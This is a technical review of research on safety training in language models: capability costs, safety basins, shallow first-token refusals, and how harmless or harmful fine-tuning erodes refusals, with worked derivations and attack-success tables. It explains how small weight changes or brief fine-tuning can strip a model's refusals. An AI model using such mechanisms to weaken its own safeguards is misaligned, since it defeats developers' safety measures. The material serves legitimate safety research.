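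SafeChain gave half the safety benefit of the short refusals and 23% of the capability loss. If capability loss grew with the square of the safety benefit, the figure would be 25%, but the match may well be a coincidence, since the two data sets push the model in different directions. On a second reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model from the DeepSeek-R1 family generated SafeChain's answers, so Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar-looking text does less damage. On a third model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points, and harmful answers rose by one point.

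*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several later remedies, including better safety examples from existing reasoning models and a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites evidence that shorter chains of thought can improve the trade-off. The problem with the short refusals may therefore have been that their thoughts were identical, not that they were short.

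### Learning from the model's own answers

If unfamiliar text does more damage, a model should forget less when it learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a visual navigation experiment in which researchers trained a model on directions such as "north" and tested it on directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised its test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

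In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Among copies that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier abilities, while the others lost much more. The researchers used no KL penalty, and attribute the difference to how far each method moved the model, as measured by KL divergence.

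Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a brief refusal 60% of the time, a refusal with an explanation 30% of the time, and compliance 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any refusal can remove the compliance and keep the two kinds of refusal in their original proportions, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on a data set where every answer is an explained refusal leads to a divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. The fine-tuned model is no safer, but its divergence is eleven times as large. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are either 0 or 1 and under some technical conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed.

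They tested the explanation in a small image-recognition network, where they could calculate the closest perfect solution exactly. Supervised fine-tuning on that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers it trains on rather than the algorithm. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes for KL divergence and forgetting comes from a quadratic fit in this network, where measures of how far the weights had moved had an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was only 0.71, which leaves about 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

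*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most tests. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting if the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers written once by the original model were not enough.

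The result is surprising at first, because supervised fine-tuning heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer in its data, which should preserve variety. Chen and colleagues explain it by representing the model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning takes probability from the old curve to cover the new answers, and the model loses 12% of its overlap with the old knowledge. Reinforcement learning mostly moves the new curve onto the new answers and leaves the old curve alone. With only one bell curve, both methods make the model forget most of the old knowledge, and reinforcement learning does so slightly more.

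These experiments did not train models to be safe. Niu and colleagues did, and in their experiment plain reinforcement learning without a KL penalty caused a large loss of capability. A safety classifier also rewards a model for refusing everything, and the policy closest to the original model that satisfies the classifier on harmful requests may still handle harmless ones badly. Training a model on its own answers probably reduces the capability it loses to safety training, but does not eliminate the loss.

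### Longer pretraining

How much capability a model loses from a given safety change also depends on how long the developer pretrained it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. Before tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse than the other at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions.

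The researchers then trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise to their weights. Noise of a fixed size raised the loss more in models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

The explanation uses a simple network that multiplies two d × d matrices and learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if noise with variance γ² is later added to each weight, having learned the feature also raises the expected loss by 2dγ²σ. Learning the feature therefore helps the noisy network only if σ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5, and learning any weaker feature improves the original network but makes the noisy one worse.

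Longer pretraining seems to raise h, the curvature in the basic calculation. The break-even size, which Springer and colleagues do not calculate, is 2g/h, so doubling the curvature halves it if the safety slope g stays the same. With g = 0.2, raising h from 4 to 8 would reduce the break-even size from 0.1 to 0.05 and the largest possible net gain from 0.005 to 0.0025. A model closer to its optimum for capability may come closer to meeting the zero-slope condition and still tolerate less safety training.

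It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Random noise also only roughly approximates safety training, which may move the weights in directions where the loss rises more slowly or more quickly. A lower learning rate can delay the decline, but in their experiments the model then often learned less of the new task.

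## How large a weight change stays predictable

Safety training seems to reduce capability through both first-order and second-order effects, and their balance depends on how far the weights move. Researchers have therefore measured how far the weights can move before simple approximations fail. The approximations get gradually worse for task loss and safety scores, but refusals can stay the same through a large weight change and then vanish.

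### Changes along one direction

In July 2026, Irina Piontkovskaia and Sergey Nikolenko published *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, a study of nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They chose eight properties and a pass mark for each before running the main tests. They trained a LoRA adapter for each model for 300 steps on five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering yes-or-no questions. Then they moved the LoRA weights from their trained values and measured the loss on 32 examples.

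The most basic test moves the weights the same distance up and down the gradient. The linear part of the change in loss has opposite signs in the two directions and the quadratic part has the same sign, so comparing the two results separates them. With a slope s and a curvature h, the ratio of the quadratic part to the linear part at distance ε is

½hε² / (sε) = hε/(2s)

A model passes if this ratio is below 0.1. The median run of every model passed at a distance of 0.01, the largest in the main test. In longer tests on three models, the loss was still nearly linear at 0.01 for all 15 combinations of model and task, but by 0.3 it was no longer linear for 11 of them.

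A distance of 0.01 is short compared with how far one training step could move the weights. AdamW moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate at every step, so at the researchers' rate of 0.0002, one step could move the 4.7 million LoRA weights of GPT-Neo 1.3B a total distance of about 0.4, though not straight along the gradient. Distances between LoRA weights are also somewhat arbitrary, because doubling one of the two thin matrices and halving the other changes the distances without changing the model.

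A predictable change can still do harm. When the loss is nearly linear, a step up the gradient produces a first-order increase in loss. A model at a stationary point would have a slope of s = 0 and fail this test at every distance. These models passed because they still had non-zero gradients for the tasks, even after 300 steps of training on them. In the worked example, with a leftover slope of 0.05 and a curvature of 4, the loss passes only up to a distance of 0.0025, and beyond 0.025 the quadratic part is larger than the linear part.

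The direction of a change matters far more at these distances. At a distance of 0.01, a move along a task's own gradient changed the loss 480 to 4,300 times as much as a move in either of two random directions. A safety change unrelated to the task should therefore barely affect the task's loss. But a safety change whose direction has a cosine of 0.01 with the gradient would still affect the loss about 5 to 43 times as much as a random change.

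The gradient also predicted the effects of much longer random changes, with total lengths of 0.5 to 3.6. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.70 to 1.00, depending on the model. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko made the random changes ten times longer, the correlation fell for all nine models, including from 0.99 to 0.46 for OLMo-7B.

Small changes in loss usually had little effect on the answers. At a distance of 0.01, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points in 13 of the 15 combinations. The main exception was Pythia-410M on yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy rose by ten points when the weights moved 0.01 down the gradient, and at a distance of 0.1 its accuracy was 73% in one direction and 27% in the other. The model had probably assigned nearly equal probabilities to yes and no on many of these questions, so a small weight change could switch its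 answer.

### Why the order of two changes matters

Developers usually make several changes, and like sequential edits to facts, these can interact. Suppose a developer takes one gradient step of size η on task A and then one on task B. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients at the start and H_A and H_B the two Hessians. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, which changes B's gradient by about −ηH_B g_A before the second step begins. In the opposite order, the step on B changes A's gradient by about −ηH_A g_B. The two orders therefore end at points that differ by about

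η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

In words, each task changes the slope that the other one will follow, and the order matters when these two effects are unequal.

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, x and y, that both start at zero. The safety loss is −x and the mathematics loss is −y(1 + 4x), so safety training raises x, and mathematics training raises y faster when x is larger. With η = 0.1, training on safety first raises x to 0.1. The slope of the mathematics loss in y is then −1.4 instead of −1, so the second step raises y to 0.14. Training on mathematics first raises y only to 0.1, and safety training then raises x to 0.1. The difference of 0.04 in y matches the formula, since g_A is (−1, 0), H_B g_A is (0, 4) and H_A is zero. Each loss is linear along its own gradient, so testing either change alone would not have revealed this interaction.

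Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko divide this difference by the distance moved and count the order as important once the ratio reaches 10%. In the example, the ratio is 23% for steps of 0.1 and 3% for steps of 0.01. They measured it on seven models and three pairs of tasks, with two training runs each. In 15 of 41 cases, order became important at a distance shorter than 0.01, where the loss along a single direction was still nearly linear. In the other 26 cases, it is unclear which limit comes first, because the main test of single changes stopped at 0.01. Overall, the distance at which order became important ranged from 0.0004 or less to 0.24, and within one model it could vary more than tenfold between pairs of tasks.

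A developer can calculate the size of the effect in advance without storing either Hessian, since the formula needs only the product of each Hessian with one vector. When the researchers used the same examples for the calculation and the training steps, the median ratio of actual to predicted differences was 1.002, which mainly confirms that the calculus is right. When they used fresh examples for the training steps, the predicted and actual differences pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine of 0.04. A developer can therefore use the calculation to detect that order matters for a pair of tasks, but not yet to choose the better order.

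None of the tasks involved safety, so no measurements yet show how strongly safety training interacts with, say, mathematics training. Training order mattered sooner when the researchers trained all the weights instead of LoRA additions. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, and AdamW's use of past gradients can make training order matter to first order. With plain gradient descent, alternating between the tasks in smaller steps reduces the difference. In the example, ten rounds of steps of 0.01 reduce it from 0.04 to about 0.004.

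### Predicting the gain in safety

The small-change argument also requires safety to improve in proportion to the size of the change. *ASCENT* relies on this in a method that fine-tunes a model on an ordinary task and periodically inserts an update meant to make the model safer. To find that update, the method has the model answer 50 harmful prompts and scores the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. It then traces the score back through the classifier and the model to estimate the gradient of safety with respect to each weight matrix.

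The update has a fixed length ρ and a maximum rank r. Any gradient matrix is a sum of rank-one components with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. The update that raises safety fastest keeps the r strongest components in their original proportions, and its predicted gain is

ρ√(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

If the gradient's components have strengths 4, 3 and 1, a rank-2 update gains 5ρ, compared with 5.1ρ for the full gradient, so dropping the weakest component loses only 2% of the gain.

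Between these updates, *ASCENT* also filters the ordinary task's training updates. It keeps any part of a task update that should improve safety along one of the components and shrinks any part that should reduce it. With the paper's settings, the filter shrinks a harmful part by at most half, so it slows the loss of safety without preventing it.

The gradient of safety changes as the model trains. After 16 steps, its main components still had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the earlier estimate for all four models on all four tasks, so *ASCENT* re-estimates them every 16 steps. Re-estimating every 24 steps instead raised the average attack success rate after mathematics training from 7.3% to 11.7%. Re-estimating every four steps lowered it to 5.3%, but accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.2%. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found similar drift in task gradients, whose main directions had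 rotated measurably after 16 to 80 steps of training on one task.

To see how far the linear prediction holds, the researchers applied updates of four lengths to Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They tested each direction forwards and backwards, and measured safety on 100 harmful prompts that had played no part in estimating the gradient. The table compares the predicted change in safety with the change that Llama Guard and GPT-4o found:

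| Length per matrix | Correlation, Llama Guard | Correct sign, Llama Guard | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correct sign, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.96 | 97.4% | 0.90 | 94.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 96.2% | 0.88 | 92.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 94.3% | 0.84 | 90.6% |
| 0.04 | 0.77 | 85.7% | 0.68 | 80.9% |

The method uses a length of 0.02, about the largest at which the prediction is still very good. GPT-4o's figures are more informative, because Llama Guard also supplied the gradient. A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size, since the correlation would still be 1 if every actual gain were half the predicted one.

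A predictable gain in safety can still come with a noticeable loss in performance. Without the filter, the safety updates lowered performance on the fine-tuning task by 2.5 to 4 points in all eight comparisons. Adding the filter brought performance back to at least the level of ordinary fine-tuning. With the full method, Llama's accuracy on math problems rose from 82.4% to 86.6%, and the success rate of attacks on it fell from 24.0% to 9.5%.

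### The safety basin

Earlier work had tested much larger changes. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They scaled the noise to each layer, so that a change of size 0.1 moved every layer by a tenth of its length, and tried sizes up to 0.5 in both directions. At each size, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for common refusal phrases.

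Within a certain distance of their original weights, all four models remained about as safe as before. Beyond it, the attack success rate rose almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. Llama 2's scores on three subjects of the MMLU knowledge test changed more gradually. The abstract algebra score peaked at a change of 0.2, and the US foreign policy score was slightly higher at 0.15 than at the original weights, as expected of a model that is not at a stationary point for every subject.

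A search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack, and Llama 2 did produce gibberish at a change of 0.5. But gibberish does not explain the whole collapse. At a change of −0.25, the model fluently began a tutorial on computer viruses and still solved a simple arithmetic problem. At +0.25, it refused to write the tutorial and failed the arithmetic problem. A basin also appeared when a classifier replaced the phrase search.

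The researchers summarise a basin with a score called VISAGE. They sample weight changes between −0.5 and 0.5 along three random directions and average 100 minus the attack success rate over the points where that rate is below 100%. The score therefore measures the basin's depth more than its width. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. Llama 3 scored 90.4 with Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the system prompt from an older version of Mistral cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8, so a basin depends on both the model and its prompt.

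Peng and colleagues propose using the score to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning, but their evidence is thin. They fine-tuned only Llama 2 and Vicuna. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. Llama 2 had the higher score and was slightly safer, but both had lost nearly all their safety. Vicuna's score is 73.3 in one comparison and 77.4 in another, so a gap of a few points may mean little.

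The contrast between safety and capability also comes partly from how they were scored. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins for knowledge, mathematics and coding as well when they marked each generated answer as right or wrong. The curve was smooth when they instead scored the probability of the right answer, as they say the earlier study did for capability. In their tests, the safety basin of Llama 3.1 8B was about as wide as its basin for general knowledge, while the safety basin of a newer Mistral model was much narrower.

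### Steep directions and a guarantee

Random noise is a mild test because it almost never points in the most harmful direction. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, the smallest change they tried destroyed every ability they measured. Fine-tuning usually falls between these extremes. Its path can also start in a flat direction and curve into a steep one, as in the quartic law for harmless fine-tuning.

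*AsFT* compares two particular directions. One is the alignment direction, the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of the base model it came from. The other is the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights. This table gives the largest change, on the paper's relative scale, that each model tolerated before becoming unsafe:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
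|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The paper describes the safe region as a narrow basin, and its method penalises all changes at right angles to the alignment direction. The harmful direction is almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, but so are random directions (0.0085), which models tolerate well. A change is therefore not dangerous just because it is at right angles to the alignment direction. The penalty works because it blocks the few harmful directions, but it also blocks a vast number of harmless ones, which could make some new tasks harder to learn.

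A wide basin does provide a guarantee that covers even the worst direction, but only for a model that runs with fresh random noise in its weights. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each weight and the noisy model gives safe answers with probability p. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance d, the clouds of noise around the old and new weights still overlap, so the average behaviour cannot change completely. Chen and colleagues apply a known theorem to show that the new probability is at least

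Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established a p of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guaranteed probability is then 78% for a move of 0.0015, 61% for 0.003 and 24% for 0.006.

These moves are extremely small. The noise shifts the model's 7.6 billion weights by a total of about 260, or 87,000 times σ, and the model tolerates it because the shift is random. A single safety update in *ASCENT* moves the same model by about 0.28, nearly 100 times σ, and at that distance the formula guarantees almost nothing. Doubling σ while keeping p the same would double the distance the guarantee covers, but real fine-tuning would still move the weights much farther than that.

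Wider basins may still help in practice. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with noise in its weights. This widened the model's basin, and the model forgot less when they fine-tuned it. They also saw the basin widen during ordinary pretraining. Springer and colleagues found nearly the opposite in small models, where noise of a fixed size did more damage after longer pretraining. It is unclear why the results differ.

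### Refusal as a threshold

A smooth change inside the model can produce a sudden change in its answers. Suppose that a model's first token decides whether it refuses a harmful request, and define the refusal margin as the logarithm of the odds of refusing. A margin of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1. If a weight change of size ε lowers the margin to 4 − 10ε, then:

| Size of change | Margin | Chance of refusal when sampling | Most likely response |
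|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% | Refusal |
| 0.1 | 3 | 95.3% | Refusal |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88.1% | Refusal |
| 0.3 | 1 | 73.1% | Refusal |
| 0.39 | 0.1 | 52.5% | Refusal |
| 0.41 | −0.1 | 47.5% | Compliance |
| 0.5 | −1 | 26.9% | Compliance |

With greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token, the output stays the same until the margin crosses zero. Peng and colleagues used equivalent settings. A developer who tested the model this way at a change of 0.2 would find no loss of safety. But most chat services sample answers at random, and at the same change their users would get a harmful answer 12% of the time instead of 2%.

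How suddenly safety collapses across a whole test depends on how much the margins vary between requests. If they all start between 3.5 and 4.5 and fall at the same rate, the attack success rate climbs from zero to 100% between weight changes of 0.35 and 0.45. If they start anywhere from 0 to 8, the success rate climbs steadily from the beginning. The steep walls of the safety basin suggest that most of the 80 requests had similar margins, or at least lost them at weight changes of similar size.

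Safety collapses on both sides of the original weights. A quadratic margin can explain this, but a linear one can't, because a linear margin that falls in one direction rises in the other. If the margin is 4 − 25α² for noise of size α, it crosses zero at −0.4 and 0.4, and at half that distance it has lost only a quarter of its value. Real margins probably have both linear and quadratic parts. Llama 2 responded differently to the request for a virus tutorial at −0.25 and +0.25, which suggests a linear part, at least for that request.

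Thresholds may be only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that, even with greedy decoding, a model's wording often changed inside the basin while its final answer stayed correct. They suspect that training also favours regions where many different sets of weights solve the same problem.

A threshold can hide benefits as well as harm, for example when steering is too weak to change an answer. Repeated changes are a greater worry, because several can each reduce the margin without changing any test answers. This would show up sooner if tests measured the probability of refusal instead of counting refusals.

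### The first few tokens

Treating one token as deciding the whole answer is a fairly accurate simplification for refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of its response. They call this shallow safety alignment. A base model with no safety training will often continue a refusal if given its opening words, and a safety-trained model will often continue a harmful answer in the same way.

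Shallow alignment makes refusals easy to undo, because only a few probabilities have to change. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for just ten steps, and it learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". The model's safety collapsed when its weights moved a short distance in the direction of this fine-tuning, while its scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

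The average KL divergence for such a change can be tiny. Moving the margin from 4 to −4 reduces the chance of refusal from 98.2% to 1.8%. If the distribution of answers within refusals and within non-refusals stays the same, the divergence on a harmful request is 3.9 nats. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the model's answers to other requests do not change, the average over all requests is 0.004 nats.

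Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that safety no longer depends on the opening alone. Suppose the margin on the first token has fallen to 2, and the model starts to comply 12% of the time. If it then refused in half of those cases, it would give a full harmful answer 6% of the time, even with the same margin.

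## How harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training

The argument for small changes also applies in reverse. If safety training leaves a model at an optimum for safety, then training it lightly on recipes or algebra should reduce safety only in proportion to ε². This holds even if safety training stopped short of the optimum, provided the developer measures safety by KL divergence from the safety-trained model's own answers to harmful requests, because the slope of that measure is zero at the start by definition.

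In practice, the loss is often large. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over ordinary instructions and answers. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer:

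| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama 2 experiments used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but extra passes through the data did not always do so. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others.

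### Why a random change should be harmless

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* begins with a calculation that makes such losses look almost impossible. It assumes that the safety-trained model gives each answer with exactly the probability its developer wants. The safety lost through a small weight change δ is then the KL divergence on safety prompts, ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix for those prompts. If fine-tuning moves n weights a total distance η in a random direction, the expected loss is

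η²Tr(F)/(2n)

The trace, Tr(F), is the sum of the curvatures in n perpendicular directions, so the average curvature in a random direction is Tr(F)/n. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and safety has a curvature of 1,000 in ten of these directions and zero in the rest. A random move of length 0.1 loses 0.00000005 nats on average. A move of the same length along one of the ten directions loses 5 nats, a hundred million times as much.

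But fine-tuning follows a gradient, which isn't random. If the gradient points even slightly along the sensitive directions, safety initially falls with the square of training time. The paper concentrates on the harder case, in which the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to those directions.

### A path that bends towards sensitive directions

The theory needs three conditions:

1. Nearly all of safety's curvature lies in a few directions.
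2. The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions at the start.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its Hessian. Training by very small steps moves the weights at a velocity of −g. This movement changes the gradient at a rate of −Hg, so the velocity changes at a rate of +Hg. After a time t, the weights have moved by

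−tg + ½t²Hg

plus terms in t³ and beyond. The first term stays out of the sensitive directions, but the second enters them if Hg has a component there. Let γ be the size of that component, with each direction weighted by the square root of safety's curvature. The weighted drift is then ½γt², and the loss is half its square:

loss ≈ γ²t⁴/8

This is the quartic law. For a small case, take two weights, x and y, that both start at zero, a task loss of −x − xy and a safety loss of 50y². At first only x affects the task loss, so training raises x and leaves y alone. Once x is positive, raising y also helps the task, and y drifts upwards as ½t². The safety loss is then about 12.5t⁴. For comparison, a task whose gradient leans slightly towards y from the start, so that y = 0.1t, produces a safety loss of 0.5t²:

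| Training time t | Loss when the path bends | Loss when the gradient leans from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00008 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The paper's fourth-power law best explains safety failures that appear late in fine-tuning, although the paper offers it as an explanation for rapid ones. Distance moved is roughly proportional to t, so the predicted loss is fourth-order in the size of the change, which makes it even smaller at first than the second-order loss that the small-change argument allows. The danger is in extrapolating from early losses. A developer who sees a loss of 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and expects it to quadruple when the run doubles in length will get sixteen times as much.

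The proof also has a gap. The formula ½δᵀFδ leaves out terms in the cube of the distance. These can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short times, so they can cancel the predicted loss. If the safety loss in the example is 50(y − ½x²)² instead of 50y², the curvature at the start is the same and all three conditions still hold, but the floor of the safe valley now bends along with the training path and the loss grows only as t⁸. An appendix excludes this example by requiring that the path bend faster than the sensitive directions rotate. The main result does not include that condition, so calling safety loss inevitable is too strong.

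### Tests of the theory

The paper's experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven data sets, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
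| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

All fine-tuning made Qwen more harmful, but Llama was as safe as before after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics. The paper's claim that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful is therefore not true of Llama.

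To explain the differences between data sets, the researchers computed an overlap score, dᵀFd. The vector d is the finished weight change, compressed to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix by a random projection, and F is the model's Fisher matrix before fine-tuning, estimated from 100 safe answers in an existing data set. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly higher for bad advice and harmful answers than for the ordinary data sets. It did not distinguish the selected Alpaca examples, perhaps because the compression adds noise. It also underestimated the harm from mathematics, which scored low but made Qwen almost as harmful as financial advice did. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which a Fisher matrix from the original model doesn't cover.

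No experiment tested the fourth-power law directly. The overlap score is essentially the second-order formula applied to a finished weight change, so it tests whether movement in sensitive directions goes with harm, but not how the weights came to move that way. The researchers did not track safety during a run or measure γ, which they say still takes too much compute to calculate. One could test the law by saving the model every few steps and plotting the logarithm of the KL divergence on safety prompts against the logarithm of training time. The line should have a slope of about 4 if the law holds and about 2 if the gradient leaned towards the sensitive directions from the start. The test might need a lower learning rate than usual, because the derivation assumes very small steps and full training on 100 examples took only 25 steps.

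The overlap score is also less of a forecast than the paper implies. A developer can compute it before running any safety tests, but only after training, because it is calculated from the finished weight change.

### A hundred harmless examples

More recent measurements show how early the damage can occur. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave some copies extra safety training, on 256 or 10,000 examples. They then trained all the weights on 100 random Alpaca examples for five passes. The table shows attack success rates on a set of harmful requests and accuracy on MMLU:

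| Model | Attacks, before | Attacks, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

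An attack success rate of zero was a poor predictor of whether a model would stay safe after harmless fine-tuning. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples was safer than the released version before fine-tuning but less safe afterwards.

Llama lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU after fine-tuning on a hundred examples, so the change was large enough to damage its general knowledge too. At the learning rate of 0.00005, a single step of AdamW could move the model's 8 billion weights a total distance of about 4.5, sixteen times the length of an *ASCENT* safety update on a model of similar size. The run had 25 steps. These results show that an ordinary fine-tuning run can almost immediately leave the range where a second-order law is useful, so they don't refute such a law for small changes.

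Longer fine-tuning added little to the safety loss. In a Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO, the attack success rate rose from zero to 67.0% after 100 examples and was 67.9% after 5,000. To see how safety loss grows during fine-tuning, researchers have to measure it within the first few steps.

Leaving out harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data can considerably reduce the damage to safety training, but does not prevent it. An earlier explanation attributed most of the damage to a few unusual examples of this kind. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by this resemblance and trained Llama on the 100 least similar. The attack success rate still rose to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With a second ranking method, from *Benign Samples Matter!*, the rate was 62% to 71%, and in one case it was higher than with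 random examples.

All of these subsets came from Alpaca, and other data can weaken safety much less. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on about 50,000 examples from either Alpaca or ORCA, another instruction collection. The attack success rate was 18.5% after Alpaca and 0.19% after ORCA, and the ORCA model was slightly more useful. ORCA was a little more similar to a set of safety data, but they considered the similarity far too low to be the full explanation. ORCA's answers came from safety-trained chat models, so they may have been closer to what Llama 2 would have written.

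Results for mathematics also conflict. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the earlier table shows no effect on Llama 3.2 3B. Some of these differences could be noise, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found surprisingly large variation in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

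### Why curvature before fine-tuning misleads

Guo and colleagues also measured the curvature for safety at each stage, using the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each block of weights. Extra safety training lowered it by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes a feed-forward module's output. For a model trained to answer science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the curvature for that task by a factor of only 1.2 in the last layer.

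By the formula ½hε², low curvature should make safety robust, yet these models lost most of their refusals. A model that refuses with near certainty shows how both can be true. If p is its chance of refusing, the Fisher information for a change in its refusal margin (the log-odds of refusing) is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 1. Suppose the margin starts at 8:

| Margin | Chance of refusal | Curvature at this margin | Loss predicted from the start (nats) | Actual loss (nats) |
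|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.024 | 4.0 |

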